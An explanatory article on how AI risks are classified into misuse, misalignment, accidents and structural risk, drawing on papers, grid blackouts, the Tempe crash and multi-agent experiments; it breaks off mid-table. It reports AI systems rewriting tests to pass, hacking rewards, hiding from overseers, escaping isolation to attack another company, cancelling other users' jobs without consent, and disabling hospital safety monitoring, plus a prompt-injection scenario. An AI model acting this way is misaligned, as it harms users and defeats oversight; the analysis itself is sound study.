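# Taxonomies of AI risk sources: misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risk

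## What a taxonomy of AI risk sources does

A taxonomy of AI risk sources sorts the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm according to where the danger starts. Researchers, AI companies and governments have drawn up many such taxonomies over the past decade and use them to decide which dangers to study, which safeguards to fund and whom to hold responsible. The number of categories and the boundaries between them vary, but four terms recur: misuse, misalignment, accident and structural risk.

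In misuse, the simplest category, a person deliberately uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, as when a swindler clones a teenager's voice and phones the grandparents to ask for bail money. The software works as designed, and the bad intent is the caller's. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The typical case in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

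Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims its developers or users did not intend. Someone tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant rewrites the tests instead of repairing the program. Some authors count this as a kind of accident, while others object to the label. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, keep the word for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, which leaves out the car that misreads a road. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.)

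Structural risk arises from incentives and interactions among many actors. Suppose employers use AI to screen job applications because they receive so many, and applicants use AI to send even more because the screening is so harsh. Hiring gets worse for both sides, even though no one has misused AI and the software has not failed. A single employer or applicant who stopped using AI would change almost nothing.

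### Source, domain and severity

Misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risk are categories of where a harm comes from. This is often mixed up with the harm's domain, which is what it affects (such as health, finance or the power supply), and its severity, which is how bad it is. The list "misuse, cyberattacks, extinction" combines a source, a domain and a severity, so a single event could belong under all three headings.

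In risk management, international standards define a "risk source" as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). High voltage is a risk source, and so is confusion about who has the authority to decide. Under this broad definition, one event can have several sources.

A hypothetical power-grid failure shows how the three questions differ. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) imagine a grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired human operator,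 short of time and information, accepts it, and the strain spreads to neighboring systems.

Suppose that the lights then go out across a region for half a day. The domain is critical infrastructure, and also health if hospitals lose power. The severity depends on how many people lose electricity, for how long, and whether anyone dies. Neither answer reveals the source, because the same blackout could have begun in quite different ways:

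| How the grid failure begins | Source |
|---|---|
| An attacker plants false instructions in the documents that the assistant reads | Misuse |
| The assistant recommends the action although it knows that its developer would not want the result | Misalignment |
| The assistant does not know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it | Accident |
| Rival utilities run their lines ever closer to the limit, because any company that holds back loses money | Structural risk |

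The overloaded line is an example from Shah and colleagues, who call it a "mistake".

Severity also depends on the scale used. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire national electricity load, and it took 12 hours to restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to the trade outlet Digital Substation, this put the event at the top of the severity scale for grid incidents. It would fall far below the threshold for catastrophe in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which is something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Risk also depends on likelihood, which safety engineers weigh together with severity. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

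Whether incidents are classified by source or by harm has legal effects. The European Union's AI Act sets reporting deadlines by the harm done: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). A company can meet these deadlines without knowing the source of the harm, and often it will have to. Investigators took almost eleven months to publish their final account of the Iberian blackout, although the loss of power was obvious immediately.

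Some databases of AI incidents use separate labels for separate questions about each case. In *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of incidents from the news, every case has a cause, one or more of seven domains, and a risk level from the EU's AI Act. The Act's levels grade uses of AI, so they are only a rough guide to how severe a particular incident was. Sidhu and colleagues see little harm in having several taxonomies, since each can help answer a different question. They worry more about conflicting legal definitions, because these determine what companies are obliged to do.

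### Tests of a taxonomy

Computer security researchers had this argument a generation earlier. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) wanted to compare attacks that organizations had described in different vocabularies. They said the categories of a satisfactory taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. They expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of these criteria, because a taxonomy only approximates the world.

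A taxonomy is exhaustive if every possible case has a place in it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) builds its taxonomy using the fault tree, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts with the outcome to avoid, splits it into branches according to the answers to a question, then splits each branch the same way. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, the final branches together cover every case. In *TASRA*, the questions concern who is accountable for the harm.

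They also show that a taxonomy can be exhaustive and still have no analytical value. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month puts every harm in exactly one category, and any two people with a calendar will agree on every case. This scheme groups the Iberian blackout, which happened on the 28th, with the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, but the grouping teaches grid engineers nothing. Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

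An easier way to cover every case is to add a category called "other", but this works only while few cases fall into it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme sorted by technical method and designed before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other". Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Koessler and Schuett, say that taxonomies reduce blind spots but warn that they can give a false sense of completeness where data are lacking.

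Mutual exclusion causes more trouble, because real events have several parts. Howard and Longstaff found that attackers generally combine methods, so a list of methods puts one attack in several categories. Their own scheme has separate headings for the attacker, tool, vulnerability, action, target, result and objective. *RiskNet* allows a case several domains but only one cause, which combines three either-or choices: human or AI system, intentional or unintentional, and before or after deployment. That makes eight possible causes. At least three fit the tampered grid assistant, and whoever labels the case has to choose one. The attacker is a human who acts intentionally, the assistant is an AI system that errs unintentionally, and the operator is a human who errs unintentionally.

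Whether two people would choose alike is something researchers can measure. Raw agreement flatters a scheme with few categories, since people will often agree by luck. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. If they agree on 80 percent of cases and chance accounts for 50 percent, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than luck.

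Causes seem to be harder to agree on than harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked the labels on a random sample of 150 using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. Agreement was much higher in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), where engineers sorted 156 service failures into four root causes and reached a kappa of 0.89 on a sample of 31. But the engineers had a written rulebook, which they had revised after a trial round, and their categories (infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine, operations) were narrow and technical. They did not have to judge what a person or an AI system had intended. The categories of misuse and misalignment require that judgment, so a score as high as 0.89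 would be surprising for them.

The remaining test is whether the label suggests a remedy. Shah and colleagues design their categories to meet it by grouping dangers that call for similar countermeasures. If a user has bad intent, the developer can restrict access and watch for abuse. If the AI system is the adversary, the developer needs better oversight in training and safeguards that hold even when training fails. Chin likewise pairs intentional harm with identity checks on customers, and unintentional harm with analysis of past failures. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and leave gaps, so their scheme's strengths and weaknesses are almost the opposite of the prime-number scheme's. For a company deciding what to build, theirs is the better choice. A statistician who wants to count incidents might reasonably disagree, because overlapping categories produce double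 counting.

### The last step and the longer causal chain

People who agree on the definitions can still put the same event in different categories, because they trace its causes back to different points. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that talk of misuse and accidents tends to pick out only the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on that person or system, although the causes usually go much further back and offer more places to intervene. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but on one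 prominent reading they helped to bring on the war and widen it while working exactly as intended.

The blackout of August 14, 2003 is a well-documented case. It hit an area with some 50 million people, according to *Interim Report* (2003), an early official account. At 14:14 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, but the operators didn't begin to suspect this for more than 90 minutes. Meanwhile three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees that had grown too close. At 16:05:57 another major line tripped, after which the cascade was difficult or impossible to stop.

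The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which was responsible for the grid's operating standards, conducted the official investigation. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to people and organizations: FirstEnergy had no means of detecting a failed alarm system and had not kept its lines clear, and the regional coordinator was watching the grid with out-of-date information. The report rejects the software and a tree as explanations, though either could be named as the last step. NERC's investigators wrote that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose".

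Causes can be traced back indefinitely, so the investigators needed a rule for where to stop. They counted something as a cause only if the blackout could not have happened without it and if all the causes together were enough to produce it. They listed everything else as "other deficiencies", including the lack of a commonly accepted standard for the distance between trees and power lines, and the failure of NERC's own compliance program to catch the violations beforehand. Another investigator could defensibly have counted either as a cause, which would make the blackout look less like one utility's negligence and more like a failure of the whole regulatory system.

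The grid assistant described by Thapa and colleagues raises the same difficulty. An investigator who stops at the operator who accepted the recommendation will find human error. One step further back, the cause is an AI system that gave bad advice, and before that, an attacker who tampered with a document. Further back still, it is a utility that connected the assistant to sources nobody was checking, perhaps under pressure to cut costs. Thapa and colleagues grant that conventional labels are useful, but object that the labels do not explain how one bad recommendation becomes a failure of the whole system. Their remedies apply at several points along the chain, including checks on where the assistant's information comes from, limits on its authority and fallback procedures for the control room.

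A long chain of causes does not by itself make a risk structural. By NERC's rule, removing any one cause could have prevented the 2003 blackout, so a better tree-cutting program at a single company might have been enough. In the "flash crash" of 2010, by contrast, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and, by Critch and Russell's account, wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. No one firm was primarily responsible, and better behavior by one of them probably would not have made much difference.

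In the Ohio case, cutting the trees would have stopped the blackout that happened but left much of the risk of a blackout in place. NERC's investigators said it might not have prevented other failures, because voltages around Cleveland were so low that afternoon that the loss of one more power plant could have caused a collapse by another route.

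## Misuse, accidents and structural risk

By 2018, most people who wrote about the dangers of AI divided them into misuse and accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a much-cited paper, traced accidents to errors such as giving a machine learning system the wrong objective. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was its counterpart on misuse. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both.

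Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, to make new kinds of attack possible, and to make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message for one particular victim. This takes so much work that attackers who wanted to reach many people have had to send less convincing messages. Automation lets them tailor a message to each victim. Among other measures, they suggested that researchers assess the risks of their work before publishing it and that developers consider licensing access to their systems.

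*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* excluded threats from the interaction of actors who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, or a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons react ever faster. It described these threats as real and urgent but beyond its scope. Allan Dafoe, one of its 26 authors, took up the omitted subject a year later with Remco Zwetsloot.

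Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that looking only at the last step before a harm suggests that a single agent could make the harm much less likely by behaving better. In many situations, they argued, the risk stays about the same when one agent changes its behavior. Analysts should therefore also ask how AI changes the incentives people face, and how existing incentives affect AI.

### How AI and incentives affect each other

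Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing incentives is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on "second-strike" forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. As long as both sides have them, neither gains by striking first. AI that sifts sensor data might let one state track the other's submarines and mobile missiles closely enough to destroy them. The other state would then have reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system was used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

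They saw a similar danger in cyber operations. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, governments have more reason to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Their economic examples are less dramatic. AI might favor large companies and so produce monopolies, or make personal data so profitable that privacy erodes. All of these harms could occur without a malfunction or malicious intent.

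Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a fatal crash to show how incentives shape AI. On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators first blamed its vision. According to the two researchers, engineers had switched that braking off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

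The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) completed its investigation nine months after their article appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It recognized the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact, as Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings. At that point Uber's design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator, who was looking at her phone. So the vision software did fail, and Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, which might have compensated for the failure.

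The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Its chairman called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). This is consistent with the argument that the misuse and accident labels focus too narrowly on the causes closest to the harm. But the board did not mention rival companies or the new chief executive in its statement of causes. The evidence for Uber's poor safety culture is considerably stronger than the evidence for market pressure.

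The perspective people take on a risk affects the policies they favor. Someone who sees misuse will try to change a malicious person's motives or access, through measures such as punishment or controls on dangerous technology. Someone who sees an accident will want more careful engineers and systems that are easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. From a structural perspective, the obvious measures are laws, liability rules and agreements that bind all the competitors at once. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB made recommendations both to Uber and to governments. It told Uber to complete a safety management system. It urged the federal regulator to require safety assessments from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and Arizona to require an application before testing.

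No regulator has that authority over countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. They conclude that states need shared norms, along with technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. They point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals can sometimes establish these.

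### Changing one actor at a time

The structural argument depends on how far the risk would fall if only one actor behaved differently. Suppose two developers are competing to build powerful AI, and each can either race or be careful. The following probabilities of catastrophe are invented for illustration.

| | Developer B races | Developer B is careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A races** | 20% | 18% |
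| **Developer A is careful** | 18% | 5% |

If only A becomes careful, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, a tenth of the total, because B is still racing. If both become careful, it falls by 15 points, or three quarters. Two reductions of 2 points would add up to only 4, so the other 11 points depend on both developers changing.

Whether the developers slow down depends on how much business they would lose by doing so. Suppose each would accept up to 5 extra percentage points of risk to keep that business. While its rival races, a developer that slows down reduces the risk by only 2 points, so it races too, but if its rival were already careful, slowing down would reduce the risk by 13 points (from 18 percent to 5), and it would slow down. Both therefore keep racing, although each would prefer that both slow down. A credible promise from each to do so might be enough to end the race.

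If each developer had to give up 14 points' worth of business to be careful, both would still be slightly better off being careful together, since each would gain 15 points of safety. But each would do better still by racing while the other held back, so a promise would not be enough, and an agreement would need inspections and penalties. If being careful meant giving up more than 15 points, both developers would rather race, and only outsiders who bear the risk would have reason to stop them. All three situations pass the test for structural risk, although they call for different policies.

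The result also depends on who counts as an actor. A government with power over both developers could cut the risk from 20 percent to 5 by passing one law. If the government counts as an actor, a single change makes a large difference, and the risk no longer looks structural. In the Tempe case, Arizona's transportation department had similar power, since it could have set conditions for every company testing cars in the state. The test is therefore most informative where no such authority exists, as between nuclear powers.

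### A perspective or a category

Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a way of looking at any risk and was never meant as a third category beside misuse and accidents. Taking a structural perspective means asking how incentives push even competent, well-meaning people toward harmful actions. This question applies to the Tempe crash, which was also partly an accident, and to a company that releases a language model to gain prestige, after which propagandists misuse it. If every risk can be examined this way, they say, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) is structural. They argue that we should instead ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with how much other measures would.

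The invented race supports them. Joint caution would remove 15 of its 20 percentage points of risk, so one could call 75 percent of the risk structural. One could equally well exclude the 4 of those 15 points that separate action accounts for, which leaves 11 points, or 55 percent. Nothing about the race determines which figure is right.

They concede, however, that it can be useful to speak of risks that arise mostly from incentives, provided the author says so and accepts vague boundaries. They also acknowledge cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as companies handing more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise go out of business. In a later comment, Clarke was more skeptical even of "mostly", writing that when something goes wrong, the cause is often a complicated mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives, and that it is unclear how anyone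 would measure which predominates.

Other authors have still used "structural risk" as a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed accident, misuse and structural risks, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article for the last. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three subcategories: those that begin in existing social structures, those that begin in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. The first two correspond roughly to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. Kilian calls the subcategories interrelated, so they too are a poor basis for calculating shares.

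The clearest conflict is with Krueger (2023), who objects to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* and writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. He recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's essay as a good primer, although they question this kind of statement. His claim makes sense if it means that better incentives would prevent most of the catastrophes people worry about. That may be true, but his short post gives no estimate to support it.

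Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several agents where no single agent is at fault. Fault is a different criterion from the counterfactual test. The Tempe crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of incentives shaping AI, would fit this definition badly because investigators found plenty of fault. Shah and colleagues use the category mainly to limit the scope of their own work, and a rough boundary is good enough for that. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they consider the structural category much bigger than the others and think its risks often need individual solutions.

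The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a related category, "systemic risks", for harms that come from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy. The report states that its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Clarke and Whittlestone's objection therefore does little to undermine this scheme or DeepMind's, because a category can organize a chapter or a research program even if its share of the risk can't be measured. The objection does apply to dividing a budget in proportion to those shares.

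### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can separate the behavior of individual AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the effect of the group by putting copies of the same model into different arrangements. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a group of agents may not have the safety properties of its members.

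In a simple demonstration from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could each send a job to one of two services. To complete the maximum of eight jobs, the group had to send at least six to one service and at least two to the other. The researchers gave the agents either the same random number or a different one each. In two models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly because different numbers helped the agents spread out. Measuring only how often an agent chose each service would not have revealed the problem.

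Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine (a manager and eight coders), all running on the same model. They did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically about 30 times for each arrangement. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

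No program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Treating 27 of them and sending everyone else home costs $144,500, or $1,445 per patient, so the agents have to choose between saving money and saving lives.

The teams' software missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' software, putting more lives at risk. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing only single agents.

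Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. The explanation worked much less well for the news task, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

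These agents had a common goal, so competition cannot explain the harm. The harm also does not clearly pass the counterfactual test for structural risk, because changing one agent's job made a large difference. When the manager put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to alter any file, the sepsis score rose by 26 points on average, though unevenly across models. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The researchers chose both software tasks because earlier work had found a gap there, and they tested only Claude models, so their figures do not show how common such gaps are.

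The agents in *Worse Together* by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) were more like the racing developers, because each served a different user and they had to share something scarce. The authors built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from three companies. In each scenario they compared one coordinator serving everybody with a team that had one agent per user. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with teams whose agents could send messages or comments to one another:

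| What the users share | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging software fixes before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with each patient's facts arriving over several calls | 85% | 70% |
| The same calendar, with all the facts in one call | 83% | 71% |

For the budget and the queue, the percentages compare the value of the completed work with that of the best possible plan. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In the fourth setting, which covered group bookings and food orders, coordinators honored one user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

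The teams failed in several ways. In the budget setting, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents ever acted in teams of four, and 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Episodes in which this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so teams sometimes achieved a better total while harming the user whose job disappeared.

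Divided loyalties are only part of the explanation, because the coordinator also saw every user's request, while each team member started with only one. The clinic results suggest that this difference in information matters. When patients gave all their facts in a single call, the gap between team and coordinator shrank to 4 points or less for three of the five models. Opus 5's gap hardly changed. Even when the facts came in pieces, some agent on the Opus 5 team had usually collected all of them by the end for the patients the team failed, but no agent had booked the appointment.

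Paliskara and colleagues also tested remedies, which bear more directly on the counterfactual test. For the food orders and bookings, they reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed. Plain reruns succeeded 46 percent of the time, and allowing only one lead agent to check out raised this only to 47 percent. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded. In the clinic, giving every agent stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent with a coordinator. In the food orders, changing the conditions for every agent worked better than changing one agent's role, but in the budget setting, adding a lead improved Claude teams of every size. Paliskara and colleagues caution that there may be no one to appoint a lead where agents meet in a system that nobody designed.

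## Whether misalignment is a kind of accident

Misalignment is an accident by the definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues used the word for any unintended and harmful behavior that emerges because developers chose the wrong objective, were careless about the learning process or made some other error in building a machine learning system. This definition depends on whether the designer wanted the result. It leaves out whether the designer could have foreseen the harm and whether the system broke down or worked extremely well, and most of the later disagreement concerns these two factors.

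The paper describes five research problems, which it illustrates with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way | The objective ignores everything except cleaning |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | The objective has a loophole |
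| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone like a candy wrapper | Asking people about every object costs too much |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Learning by trial and error allows disastrous trials |
| Distributional shift | Use its office methods on a factory floor | The training did not prepare it for the new setting |

More training might teach the cleaning robot not to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or not to use office cleaning methods that are dangerous in a factory. It would not stop the robot from knocking over a vase to clean faster or switching off its vision to avoid seeing messes, because those failures come from a bad objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data.

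In 2016, public discussion of AI accidents often featured superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought these scenarios led to needless speculation, so they chose everyday problems like these, which machine learning researchers could experiment on right away with familiar methods. They still expected the same problems to become more important as AI systems gained autonomy.

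At DeepMind, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) built small test environments for problems of this kind. In each one, the learning agent observes its reward but not a separate performance score. If the reward and the score differ, the agent can earn full reward while behaving badly, which is a specification problem. For example, a robot might earn reward for seeing no mess when its designer wants a clean office. If the reward and the score match, the challenge is to do well despite changed conditions or an adversary, which is a robustness problem.

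DeepMind added a third category, assurance, in 2018. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the purpose of assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyze and understand a system. Assurance matters most when a system's behavior looks fine from outside. But all three categories describe properties of the system, so they don't cover a developer who knew about a fault and released the system anyway.

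### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

In another of the 2016 examples, the cleaning robot might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. Unlike a faulty brake, which stops working, the robot is working well toward the wrong goal.

The difference affects how far engineers can trust backups and tests. If a car has two independent brakes and each fails once in 1,000 stops, both will fail on the same stop about once in a million stops. This calculation doesn't hold for an AI system that searches for a way past both safeguards, because whatever defeats the first may also help defeat the second. Tests can also mislead engineers, because a system that behaves well only while people are watching will pass them.

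In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. About 700 AI agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. As far as anyone has alleged, nobody at OpenAI wanted this, so it meets the 2016 definition of an accident, even though the agents had to carry out many steps correctly to compromise systems at two companies.

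Other AI failures look much more like breakdowns. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times over and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is the scatter around that average. Suppose two AI systems are meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. One always sets the thermostat to 23. The other sets it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first system's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The first error resembles steady pursuit of a wrong aim, and the second an industrial accident.

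The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a goal. Larger models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers expect that future AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong aim consistently.

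That forecast goes further than the evidence. The tasks had correct answers or clear tests of success, so the developers were unlikely to have specified the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the goal were badly specified. The models they tested also date from 2025. It is hard to see 700 agents attacking the same company as random error. The share of errors also doesn't measure the share of harm, since one sustained attack can do more damage than a thousand random slips.

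### Krueger's objection and the replies

Krueger objected in 2023 to the other omission, the developer's foresight. He thinks "accident" wrongly suggests an event that no one could have predicted, while "misuse" wrongly suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He therefore expects reckless and negligent use of AI unless regulation prevents it. If a catastrophe follows, he argues, the people responsible should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. He also worries that "accident" makes it sound as if developers just need to be more careful, when they have incentives to be less careful.

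Several researchers answered in the comments that engineers use the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth associates it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how he thinks industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, later first author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. Steven Byrnes mentioned that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned a great deal of blame.

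Usage varies, though. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, noted that road safety specialists are moving away from "accident" because it seems to excuse the driver. Byrnes found Krueger's reading of the word bizarre but accepted that others might share it, and said he would try to add a brief clarification in future.

Byrnes was more insistent that people need some way to make the underlying distinction. If an AGI kills everyone, the people who turned it on either wanted that or didn't. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming he means the first case, however often he explains that he means the second. Rob Bensinger likewise separates harm that developers intended from harm they did not. If a would-be dictator lost control of an AI system, he would count the resulting harm as an accident, because the dictator's wishes would no longer affect the outcome.

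Bensinger's own complaint about "accident" is that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. But he disagreed with a suggestion to replace it with "recklessness". He thought machine learning researchers who don't feel reckless would decide that the warning wasn't meant for them, and that attention would shift from the AI system to the psychology of its makers.

The two sides ended up closer than the title of Krueger's post suggests. Krueger explained that he mainly objects to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a pair that covers everything. Byrnes agreed that the pair works badly for AGI and offered a case that fits neither word. Two countries at war each tell an AGI to help them win, and between them the two systems wipe out humanity. Each system does roughly what its designers asked, and neither country need be a bad actor. The discussion left open a question Krueger had put to Bensinger,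 which was whether a developer "intends" only the outcomes it seeks or also those it knows about or could predict.

### The ladder of culpability

A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing criminal law's long-standing categories, which run from intent through oblique intent, recklessness and negligence down to accident. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains the tests that English law and the Model Penal Code, an American template for state criminal laws, apply to most of these categories.

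A person intends a result directly if bringing it about is the purpose of the act. The result needn't be likely. An assassin who hits someone from very far away still intended to hit them, even if the shot would probably miss. Oblique intent covers side effects the person knows are practically certain. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money may not want to kill the passengers but knows they will almost certainly die, and in England that can be enough for murder.

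Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person may be unaware of the risk but should have known about it. In an accident, nobody could have expected the person to know. Ashton's own ranking ends with strict liability instead of accident, and strict liability requires only proof of the harm, whatever the person's state of mind.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages hospital computer networks. In the company's tests, the agent sometimes switched off safety monitoring to finish its work sooner. The company releases the agent, which later switches off the monitoring at a hospital, and patients die.

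| Rung | What the company knew when it released the agent |
|---|---|
| Intent | Its executives wanted the hospital's systems to fail and chose this agent because it might make that happen |
| Oblique intent | They wanted only the revenue but knew that deaths were practically certain |
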